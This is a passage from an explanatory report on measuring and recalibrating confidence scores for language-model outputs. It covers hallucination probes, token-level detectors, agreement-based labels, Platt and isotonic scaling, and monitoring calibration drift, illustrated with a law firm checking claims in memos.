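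For Müller and colleagues' long scientific answers, both methods tended to give high scores whether the answer was right or wrong. Errors seem to be harder to detect in longer answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* also asked two Llama models whether sentences from their own answers contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, and training the models for the task helped only slightly.

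The confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models with public weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. They did this for every option, so the "own" answers included many that the model would not have chosen. These are the average increases when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

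| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Chosen phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +0.252 |

Confidence rose in every model with every method, but by very different amounts. The stated percentage rose by 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Right and wrong options appeared equally often in both versions, so a difference in the answers can't explain the rise.

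Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no retraining. They present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This is worth trying, but their test exaggerates how much a law firm would gain. Only one option in four is correct in the test, so a model that stated 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and anything that lowers confidence will usually help. When 90% of claims are correct, the same change could make the scores too low.

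### Probes for invented names and dates

A model's internal calculations may contain information that its answer about itself leaves out. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, in this case whether the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* built its training set from prompts asking for long, detailed answers on specialist topics, famous people, research with citations and landmark US court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled them. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or couldn't settle it. Training for the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, used about 25,000 answers.

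To test the labels, they planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude examined only 729 of them. It labelled all 729 correctly, but it also rejected 15.8% of the correct entities. If 90% of entities were correct, Claude would label only about 76% as correct (0.842 × 0.9).

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activations $h_i$ of token $i$ by fitted weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and uses the logistic function $\sigma$ to squeeze the result between 0 and 1:

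$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

A stronger version adds low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights in the layers below the probe. They change the activations so that errors are easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. On Llama 3.1 8B, unrestrained adapters cut accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising departures from the original model's token probabilities raised accuracy to 71.2%, and AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

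The labels cover whole entities, although often only one token is at fault. In "born in 2002", it may be just the final "02". The training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \ell\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log penalty, $y$ is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound, and $w_i$ is now a weight of 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for all others. The first part penalizes every token separately, and the second penalizes only the highest-scoring token in each entity $s$. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of a wrong "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part is 6.3, mostly from the harmless words, and the second is only 0.1. If the date were right, the same scores would make the second part 2.3. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe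 learns from all the tokens at first and later from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

The tests also used the highest token score in each entity, or in the whole answer for mathematics. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
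| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical conversations from HealthBench and no mathematics, so the probes learned more than patterns specific to their training prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, and semantic entropy slightly beat it on mathematics.

On long factual answers, the probe with adapters flagged 72% of the hallucinated entities and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If it did equally well on the law firm's 1,000 claims, it would flag 72 of the 100 wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Checking all 162 flagged claims would take about 16 hours. A random sample of 162 claims would contain only about 16 errors.

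A firm whose memos come from a closed model could run the finished text through an open model with a probe. To test this, the researchers trained a probe with adapters for each of five models and applied it to the other models' answers. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. Probes from larger models did better, and errors in smaller models' answers were easier to find. But all five models had answered the same kinds of prompt, so the result is stronger evidence that probes work across models than that they would work on legal memos.

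Probes trained on long answers also did well on trivia, while those trained only on trivia fell about 0.10 short on long answers. A firm therefore can't avoid the expense of labelling long texts by training on short questions. Entity labels also miss some errors that matter to lawyers, such as a real case cited for something the court never held.

The reported measures, AUROC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, test ranking only. Another experiment allows a crude check of calibration. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and the software replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, well under half of the remaining answers should have been wrong. Llama 3.3 70B got 50% of them wrong, Gemma 2 9B 77% and Qwen 2.5 7B 89%. The probes' scores were therefore much too low on these questions, though they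 ranked entities well elsewhere.

### A detector that works on finished text

TokenHD, the detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, is a separate language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It gives each token in a finished answer a score from 0 to 1, without needing the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

The detector's developers trained it on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. Four critic models marked the mistakes, and each token's label was a weighted average of their marks. The developers set the weights using a validation sample with better labels, so weaker critics counted for less. For testing, GPT-5 and o3 labelled new GPT-4o-mini solutions to problems from four sets, including two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

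The main measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. A perfect F1 is 100.

| Model | F1 on solutions with errors | Tokens left unflagged in sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 61 to 65 | 89% to 95% |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64 to 69 | 96% to 99% |
| QwQ-32B, one of the critics | 51 to 56 | 99% to 100% |
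| o4-mini, another critic | 68 to 76 | Almost 100% |

Even the smallest detector had a higher F1 than the much larger QwQ-32B, though it raised more false alarms. No version of the detector matched o4-mini. The labels came from other models, so text containing a mistake that GPT-5 and o3 both missed is labeled as sound. All these figures use a single threshold, 0.5, so they don't measure calibration or ranking over the whole scale.

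TokenHD's training actually works against calibration. Wrong tokens are rare, so the developers multiply the penalty on them by the share of sound tokens in the answer, and the penalty on sound tokens by the share of wrong ones. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the tokens in every answer is wrong. For a token whose true chance of being wrong is $q$, the score that minimises the expected penalty is then

$$s = \frac{(1-\pi)\,q}{(1-\pi)\,q + \pi\,(1-q)}$$

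If 5% of tokens are wrong, a token with a 5% chance of error should get a score of 0.50, and one with a 20% chance should get 0.83. A reader who took these scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk. The formula doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the weighting can help detection, but the scores need converting before they can be read as probabilities.

### Calibrated to agreement

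*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of a probe with about 25 million parameters. The probe uses activations from three layers of a model, taken during the model's normal pass through the text, to mark where each claim starts and ends and give it an uncertainty score.

The labels are based on agreement among a model's own answers, without any outside source. The main model, Qwen3-14B, answered each of 20,000 prompts once at temperature 0 and 20 more times at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.6 split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the other 20 answers supported, contradicted or omitted each claim. A claim's label is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, four contradict it and four omit it, the label is 4/16, or 0.25.

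On test answers to 2,000 prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.939 for identifying claims with a label of at least 0.5. The average over five training runs was 0.930. Probes for four other models had similar AUROCs, from 0.908 to 0.944. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.526, but Zhang and colleagues computed one P(True) score per answer and applied it to every claim in that answer, so it couldn't distinguish between claims in the same answer. A simpler probe that was given the correct claim boundaries was a fairer comparison, and its AUROC was 0.881.

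The ECE was very low, at 0.013, but it appears to measure calibration against the agreement labels rather than the truth. If so, a score of 0.25 accurately predicts how often 20 more answers would contradict the claim, without the need to generate them, but the test doesn't establish how often such claims are false.

### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

Zhang and colleagues also collected evidence on truth. Five annotators from outside the team checked 2,000 claims and had to cite an external source for every verdict. The last column below multiplies the number of claims by the share that were wrong:

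| Agreement label (0 = no contradictions) | Claims | Wrong, according to annotators | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Claims that the model's other answers contradict more often are clearly more likely to be wrong. But about a quarter of all the errors were in the first row, among rarely contradicted claims, which an agreement-based score rates as the safest.

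Semantic entropy can miss a mistake even if the model doesn't make it every time. If the model gives the wrong deadline 95% of the time, all ten answers will agree on it in about 60% of trials (0.95^10), giving a semantic entropy of zero. Asking 100 times would measure the 95% more precisely but wouldn't show that the deadline is wrong.

A probe trained on agreement labels has the same weakness, because repeated falsehoods are labeled safe in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested their probe against the annotators' verdicts, discarding the most uncertain 20% of claims cut the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%, a larger reduction than with any rival they tested. But even among the 40% of claims with the lowest uncertainty, 6.3% were wrong.

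Recalibration could lower the confidence assigned to unanimous answers from 1.0 to, for example, 0.94, which might be accurate on average. It couldn't identify which 6% are wrong, because all unanimous answers have the same agreement score. Identifying them requires other information, such as the cited case. A probe trained on web-checked labels might also help, if the activations for repeated falsehoods differ from those for facts.

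A claim can also be correct when the model's answers disagree. Of the claims with a label of at least 0.5, 22.3% were correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these correct claims and found that the answers really did conflict in 40. The model had given the right answer first but didn't give it consistently.

### Is discrimination the main shortage?

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that researchers can already get well-calibrated confidence from language models, but that the models cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They focus on factual questions with clear answers, which the models answer without searching.

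They give the example of a simulated model that is well calibrated, gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% discards 52% of the valid answers. That share would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

For 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and ends with 360. The number of wrong answers left depends on what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of all questions, including those whose answers the model withholds, the figures fit a simple calibrated model in which confidence follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 2. That simple model has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of about 0.72, and it discards about half of its right answers to reach the target. On this reading, 50 of the simulated model's 410 remaining answers are wrong, so users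 see wrong answers 12% of the time. To lower that share to 5%, the simple model would have to discard nearly 90% of its right answers.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and AUROCs for GPT-4o-mini on biographies were only 0.68 to 0.72. They also note that most leading models answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and make many errors. The more accurate models refuse many questions they could have answered correctly.

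The trained detectors seem to contradict this, since their AUROCs reach 0.90 and above. But their test sets differ in ways that affect the figure:

| Test | AUROC | What makes it hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with adapters, LongFact | 0.90 | The same annotating model labelled the training and test answers |
| Probe with adapters, TriviaQA | 0.98 | Includes only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five |
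| SpanUQ's probe | 0.94 | The labels record agreement, not truth |

The TriviaQA test leaves out the questions that the model answers inconsistently, which are often the hardest to classify, and token entropy also scored 0.84 there. LongFact provides better evidence, because the probe scored 0.90 on the same entities for which semantic entropy scored 0.71. Activations therefore seem to contain information that repeated sampling misses. But some of the difference may come from the labels. Entities that the web search couldn't confirm or refute counted as hallucinated, so a probe could score well partly by flagging obscure details, whether true or false.

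SimpleQA allows a more direct comparison, because its questions resemble the ones that Yona and colleagues have in mind. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, converted to answers per 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Stopping at any token above 0.5 | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. The same calculation gives between 0.65 and 0.80 for the other four models. These are rough estimates, each from a single threshold, but they put the trained probes within the range that Yona and colleagues describe. Their argument therefore holds up on difficult facts, while the LongFact results suggest that detectors can do considerably better on the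 mixture of easy and obscure details in a long answer.

Yona and colleagues propose that models should keep uncertain answers and say how uncertain they are. They call an answer uncertain if the model would probably contradict it when asked again. Falsehoods that a model repeats every time would remain. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

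Weak discrimination creates extra work for a firm that checks doubtful claims instead of discarding them. If the 1,000 answers in the simulation were claims in memos, lawyers would check the 590 that the model withheld. At six minutes each, the checks would take 59 hours, and 390 of the claims would turn out to be right. The 50 wrong claims among the other 410 would still reach the client.

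## Recalibrating a score and testing it on new material

A score can rank claims well and still be badly wrong as a probability. TokenHD's training, for example, can lead it to score a token at 0.50 when the chance of error is only 5%. Recalibration fits a mapping from raw scores to probabilities, using claims that people have labelled. It changes only the scores, so the firm doesn't need to retrain the model or rewrite memos.

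### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on the log-odds of a score, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for a score of 0.50, 2.2 for 0.90 and 3.9 for 0.98. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number $a$, adds a number $b$, and turns the result back into a probability with the logistic function:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(p)\,+\,b)}}$$

Software chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the best log score on the labelled claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that temperature scaling is the same formula with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. It has only one number to fit, the temperature $T$, and a value above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.

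The firm's score from the earlier table was overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom. Fitting it to all 1,000 claims gives $T = 1.26$ for temperature scaling and $a = 0.53$, $b = 0.81$ for Platt scaling. The last column shows isotonic regression, a more flexible method:

| Raw score | Accuracy | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
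| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ECE: 0.048 | | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Brier skill: 0.01 | | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Temperature scaling corrects the two high scores, but it moves 0.70 further from its true value of 0.80 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. It can't move any score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Temperature scaling cannot bring a confidence of 0.9 below 0.5, which probably explains a result in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026). The paper fitted several methods to half of a model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. A model that overconfident must get most answers wrong, so its average confidence should be below 0.5. On MMLU, where the raw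 ECE was only 0.176, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026).

### Isotonic regression and the number of labels

Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes it as a monotone, piecewise-constant mapping, meaning a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. The accuracies in the firm's four groups already rise with the raw score, so the method returns them unchanged. In a smaller sample, they might not. Suppose 15 of 20 claims at 0.70 were correct (75%) and 8 of 10 at 0.50 (80%). The lower-scored group would be more accurate, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give all 30 claims a score of 23/30, or 0.77.

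A flexible mapping such as isotonic regression can also fit chance patterns in the labels. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) avoids it for this reason. In all three tests in *Wired for Overconfidence*, isotonic regression had a higher ECE than Platt scaling. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell et al., 2026) reports better results with isotonic regression on mathematics problems, where 50 labelled answers were often enough for a large improvement.

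Ma and colleagues also found that easier problems required more labels, because a small random sample of mostly correct answers contains few errors to learn from. The firm would have the same problem, since with 90% of claims correct, 50 labels would include about five errors, and 16 labels would include none 19% of the time. A few hundred labels, with 20 or 30 errors among them, would be a safer start for Platt scaling.

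### Why the ranking doesn't improve

A strictly increasing mapping keeps every pair of claims in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this formally. The firm's AUROC is 0.69 with the raw score and in each of the three corrected columns. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties where it merges groups.

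Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores only if $a$ is positive. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, on P(True) scores from Qwen3-4B, the fitted $a$ was −0.30, so higher raw scores became lower probabilities. ECE still fell, from 0.058 to 0.032. If the firm's fitted $a$ is zero or negative, it should question the score itself instead of using the mapping.

### Using the subject as well as the score

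Better ranking requires information that isn't in the score. In the earlier example of 300 claims scored at 0.85, 96% of the contract claims and 74% of the tax claims were correct. A mapping based only on the score must give all 300 the same number. Using the subject as well, it can give the contract claims 0.96 and the tax claims 0.74, which raises AUROC within this group from 0.50 to 0.72.

Fitting one mapping per subject works if there are only a few subjects and they don't overlap. But a claim can belong to several groups at once, as when a claim about tax is also a citation or rests on an old source. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated at every confidence level within each group, even if the groups overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms the groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language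 model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt concerns mathematics.

The basic procedure rounds the scores and finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by the combination's size. It shifts the scores in that combination by their average error, then searches again. Correcting one combination can disturb an earlier correction, so the procedure may need many rounds, but it's guaranteed to stop.

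Some combinations contain very few claims, which makes overfitting likely. The improved version corrects larger sets, such as all claims in a group that score below a given value. It also fits a scaling formula instead of a constant shift, and stops when the error on a separate set of claims no longer falls.

On law questions from MMLU, averaged over several older models, the improved version cut the squared calibration error from 0.126 to 0.0085. Simple scaling that ignored the groups achieved nearly all the same gain, reaching 0.0096. The difference was larger for computer science (0.025 with groups, 0.037 without). The firm should therefore try Platt scaling first and add groups only where its subgroup results show opposite errors.

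Lin and colleagues tried a related approach on code revisions, fitting a separate Platt mapping to each cluster of similar cases. This improved on a single mapping mainly for changes requested by code reviewers, and less for repairs of bugs and security faults.

### Splitting the sample by memo

Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0 in the table because the same 1,000 claims served for fitting and testing. A fair test needs claims that had no influence on the mapping:

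1. Put memos on the same client matter together, since they may share facts and mistakes.
2. Draw about 30 of the 50 memos at random for fitting and keep the other 20 for testing.
3. Choose between temperature, Platt and isotonic methods using only the 30 fitting memos, split again if necessary.
4. Apply the chosen mapping once to the 20 test memos, and compute the intervals by resampling whole memos.

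Splitting the claims at random would put claims from the same memo in both the fitting and test sets. Errors with a single cause could then be used both to fit the mapping and to test it, which would make the result look too good. Working with code, Lin and colleagues avoided this by fitting on 1,917 bugs from 1,123 repositories and testing on 777 bugs from 489 other repositories.

Twenty memos make a small test set, but with cross-validation the firm can test on all 50. It divides the memos into five sets of ten, fits the mapping on four sets, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every set has been the test set. It can then fit the final mapping on all 50 memos.

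### A test on faulty code

The most detailed test of recalibration for parts of answers, rather than whole answers, used computer code. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, David Gros and Prem Devanbu gave GPT-4o 1,775 programming problems. Its code passed hidden tests on 822 of them.

For each failure, Gros and Devanbu asked two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, to repair the program while changing as little as possible. They gave the models the failed tests and, where one existed, a reference solution. From the repairs that passed every test, the researchers kept the one with the fewest changed or added lines. If no repair passed every test, they used the reference solution as the patch, and if there was no reference solution, they dropped the problem.

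Comparing a program with its patch labels each token as correct or wrong. A token is correct if the patch keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it, and a line is correct if all its tokens are. In one example, the only mistake was a ">=" on the third line, so the program had one wrong token and one wrong line. By this definition, about 30% of GPT-4o's tokens were wrong.

They then compared four kinds of confidence:

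- **Token probability:** the model's own probability for each token, with the minimum used for a line.
- **Repeated sampling:** the share of five further attempts that kept the token.
- **Stated confidence:** a number that the model gave for each line, which also served for every token in it.
- **Probes:** classifiers trained on the activations of Qwen2.5 Coder models with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters as they read the code.

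Five-fold cross-validation gave these token-level results for GPT-4o, before and after Platt scaling:

| Method | AUROC | Raw ECE | Raw skill | Scaled ECE | Scaled skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.24 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
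| Probe, 7 billion | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

For whole lines, the order after scaling was slightly different. The larger probe still had the highest skill (0.22), but stated confidence (0.17) ranked above repeated sampling (0.13), and token probability had a skill of only 0.03.

### Collapse to the base rate

Choosing a method by scaled ECE would favor token probability, which has the lowest skill of the five. Platt scaling removed almost all of its calibration error but could not improve its weak ranking. When raw scores barely separate right tokens from wrong ones, the best-fitting $a$ is small, and nearly every token gets a probability close to the base rate, here about 0.70. These probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated but give a programmer very little help in finding the wrong tokens.

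Repeated sampling also started with negative skill, but it ended much higher, at 0.13, because its scores already ranked tokens fairly well. The smaller probe gained almost nothing because training had already fitted it to labels of this kind.

A narrow spread of corrected scores is a simple warning sign. Lin and colleagues count how many of ten equal confidence ranges contain any scores. They describe earlier work on program repair in which Platt scaling left all the scores in a single range.

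The same thing happens outside code. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) asked models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 0.441 to 0.033. They report that such corrections tend to bunch the scores near the base rate, and they prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the scores.

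The preference for temperature scaling looks mistaken, because Platt scaling with a positive $a$ also keeps the ranking and had a better Brier score (0.215 against 0.251). Always stating 0.5 would score 0.250, so temperature scaling seems to have collapsed the probabilities too, but to 0.5 instead of the base rate. The bunching comes mainly from weak scores, so changing the scaling formula won't fix it.

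### Problems from a new source

In the main comparison, Gros and Devanbu trained and tested the probes on a mixture of the same four datasets. They also trained the probes on three datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the token-level skill for GPT-4o's code. Repeated sampling needs no training, so its figures are separate results for each dataset. The share of wrong tokens is an estimate from their totals.

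| Test dataset | Tokens wrong | 0.5B probe, raw | 0.5B probe, scaled | Sampling, raw | Sampling, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2% | −1.28 | 0.00 | −4.66 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 17% | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28% | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.31 | 0.11 |
| RepoCod | 49% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The probe's skill fell from 0.13 to 0.05 at best. Even the scaled figures are somewhat inflated, because their mappings were fitted to labels from the test dataset.

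RepoCod is the most realistic of the four, with tasks from popular projects on GitHub. Gros and Devanbu call it the worst case for the probes. This is true for code written by Qwen2.5 Coder, the other model they tested, where the scaled skill on RepoCod was 0.01 or less. For GPT-4o's code, the probes did worse on HumanEval+. The low error rate there probably explains much of the difference, since a probe trained on code where about 30% of tokens are wrong will predict far too many errors in code where only 2% are.

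Repeated sampling did best on the realistic code where the probes struggled, with a scaled skill of 0.17 on RepoCod against the probes' 0.03. A team that works in its own repositories and can't label a thousand programs should probably start with sampling, although it has to generate five extra programs each time. Sampling also needs labels for scaling, because another attempt may solve the same problem differently, which makes correct tokens look doubtful.

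Gros and Devanbu also applied a probe trained only on code to 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of natural-language answers with and without hallucinations. The AUROC was a surprisingly good 0.72. But the mapping fitted on code left the scores overconfident, and even a new mapping fitted on HaluBench raised the skill only to 0.07.

These figures have several limits. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B are now several generations old, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. A patch only approximates the error, because a fault can often be fixed in several ways and a patch from the reference solution replaced 65% of the tokens on average. The figures also exclude 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failures, which had no working patch. Nearly all of these came from LiveCodeBench, and they were probably the worst programs. Gros and Devanbu add that they had no untouched test set for their choice of probe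 design.

### When a mapping needs refitting

A mapping is fitted to one model on one kind of task, and it can make calibration worse if either changes. Ma and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems. ECE rose by 0.66, to about 0.82. Llama was right 82% of the time, so Qwen's mapping must have pushed nearly every confidence close to zero. The suitable temperature was 3.9 for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama.

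Applying a mapping to different material can also worsen calibration. For Llama, a mapping fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on a harder version of the problems, but one fitted on the harder version raised ECE on GSM8K by about 0.2.

Afrin and Shihab ran a broader test, in which models stated how likely another model's answer was to be correct. In 34% of 448 transfers between eight kinds of task, Platt scaling fitted on one task made the Brier score worse on the other. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task made it worse only 9% of the time. Each task had 40 items, so individual results are noisy, but a few labels from the new task clearly worked better than a mapping fitted on a different task.

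| Change | How the firm can notice |
|---|---|
| New model version | Record the exact version with every memo; ask the vendor about silent updates |
| New prompt or temperature | Rerun a fixed set of old requests and compare the average scores |
| New subject | Compare errors found with errors expected, separately for each subject |
| New base rate | Label a small random sample every month |

The firm should refit the correction after a new model version or prompt, without waiting for a problem. The other changes can happen gradually, so the firm also needs a regular check. Each month, lawyers could label one claim from each of 100 memos. If the corrected scores average 0.90 and are still calibrated, the lawyers should find about ten errors, and they would find 17 or more by chance in only about 2% of months. If the firm used 17 errors as its alarm threshold, it would detect a doubling of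 the error rate to 20% about four times in five, but a rise to 15% only about one time in three, so it should also add up the results over several months.

Afrin and Shihab show that calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.80, the ECE is at least 0.10. A small gap doesn't prove good calibration, since the firm's original score had a small gap but was poorly calibrated.

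Monitoring only the scores takes less work than labeling claims, but it can't replace labeling. Suppose a new batch of claims gets the same scores whether 25% or 75% of them are correct. Any single probability the firm assigns will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

If only the base rate has changed, the firm can use a shortcut and multiply the odds of every score by the same factor. When accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the odds that a claim is correct fall from 9:1 to 4:1, so the factor is 4/9 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.89. This assumes that right claims and wrong claims each have the same spread of scores as before. Afrin and Shihab tested a version that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in simulations built to meet the assumption, but it made the Brier score worse in about half of the real transfers.

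## Asking reviewers for a probability and scoring the answer

A firm can test a reviewer's ratings the same way it tests a software score, but only if the question has a checkable answer and the reviewer answers honestly. Whether the answer can be checked depends on how the question is worded, and whether the reviewer is honest depends on how the firm scores the ratings and what the reviewer gains or loses from the score.

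### Wording the question

Suppose the law firm asks reviewers, "How much do you trust this answer?" One reviewer writes 7 out of 10 because the prose is careful, and another writes 7 because two of the five citations look unfamiliar. Nobody can check either rating later, because no event would make a trust rating of 7 right or wrong.

"What is the probability that this citation exists and supports the sentence?" names one unit (the citation) and one event (the case exists and supports the sentence). It still needs a standard of truth, which can be the written rules that the firm already uses to label claims. Vague questions in other fields need the same changes:

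| Field | Vague question | Question that someone can score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Is this summary reliable? | What is the probability that this dose matches the hospital's current drug list? |
| Programming | Does this function look right? | What is the probability that this function passes the hidden tests? |
| Law | Is this memo sound? | What is the probability that this filing deadline is correct under today's rules? |

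The citation question has two conditions, that the case exists and that it supports the sentence, and a hurried reviewer may answer only the easier one. A lawyer who is 97% sure the case exists, and 85% sure that if it exists, it supports the sentence, should answer 82%. Asking for the two numbers separately takes longer, but the firm learns whether the lawyer suspects an invented case or a misread one.

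The questions should all ask for the chance that a claim is right, or all ask for the chance that it is wrong. If the two are mixed, reviewers will sometimes enter 5 when they mean 95.

### Percentages, words and five-point scales

A percentage is the easiest answer to score, but people can't use the whole scale. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes an app in which users answer practice questions and state their confidence. The app accepts nothing above 99%, partly because people find it hard to grasp very small differences in probability and would need an unrealistic amount of practice to become calibrated on 1-in-1,000 events.

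Verbal labels feel more natural, but one reviewer's "likely" may mean 70% and another's 90%. Five-point scales have the same problem, and their numbers tempt analysts to treat the points as evenly spaced. Suppose a reviewer skims the firm's 1,000 claims and rates each from 1 to 5 before the lawyers look them up (invented figures):

| Rating | Claims | Correct | Evenly spaced value | Observed accuracy |
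|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, certainly right | 500 | 485 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 4, probably right | 300 | 276 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3, unsure | 120 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2, probably wrong | 60 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1, certainly wrong | 20 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Claims that the reviewer called "probably wrong" were right 65% of the time, but their 35% error rate was more than three times the average, so the ratings were still informative. With the evenly spaced values, the ratings have a Brier skill score of −0.21, which makes them look worse than stating 0.90 for every claim. Replacing those values with the observed accuracies raises the score to 0.14.

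The second mapping is a form of recalibration, so the firm should fit it on one set of memos and test it on another, and should merge groups with few claims. The true accuracy of the 20 claims rated 1 could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.72, so the firm might combine them with the claims rated 2 and give all 80 a value of 0.61. A separate mapping for each reviewer would account for reviewers meaning different things by "probably", but it would require several hundred labelled claims per reviewer.

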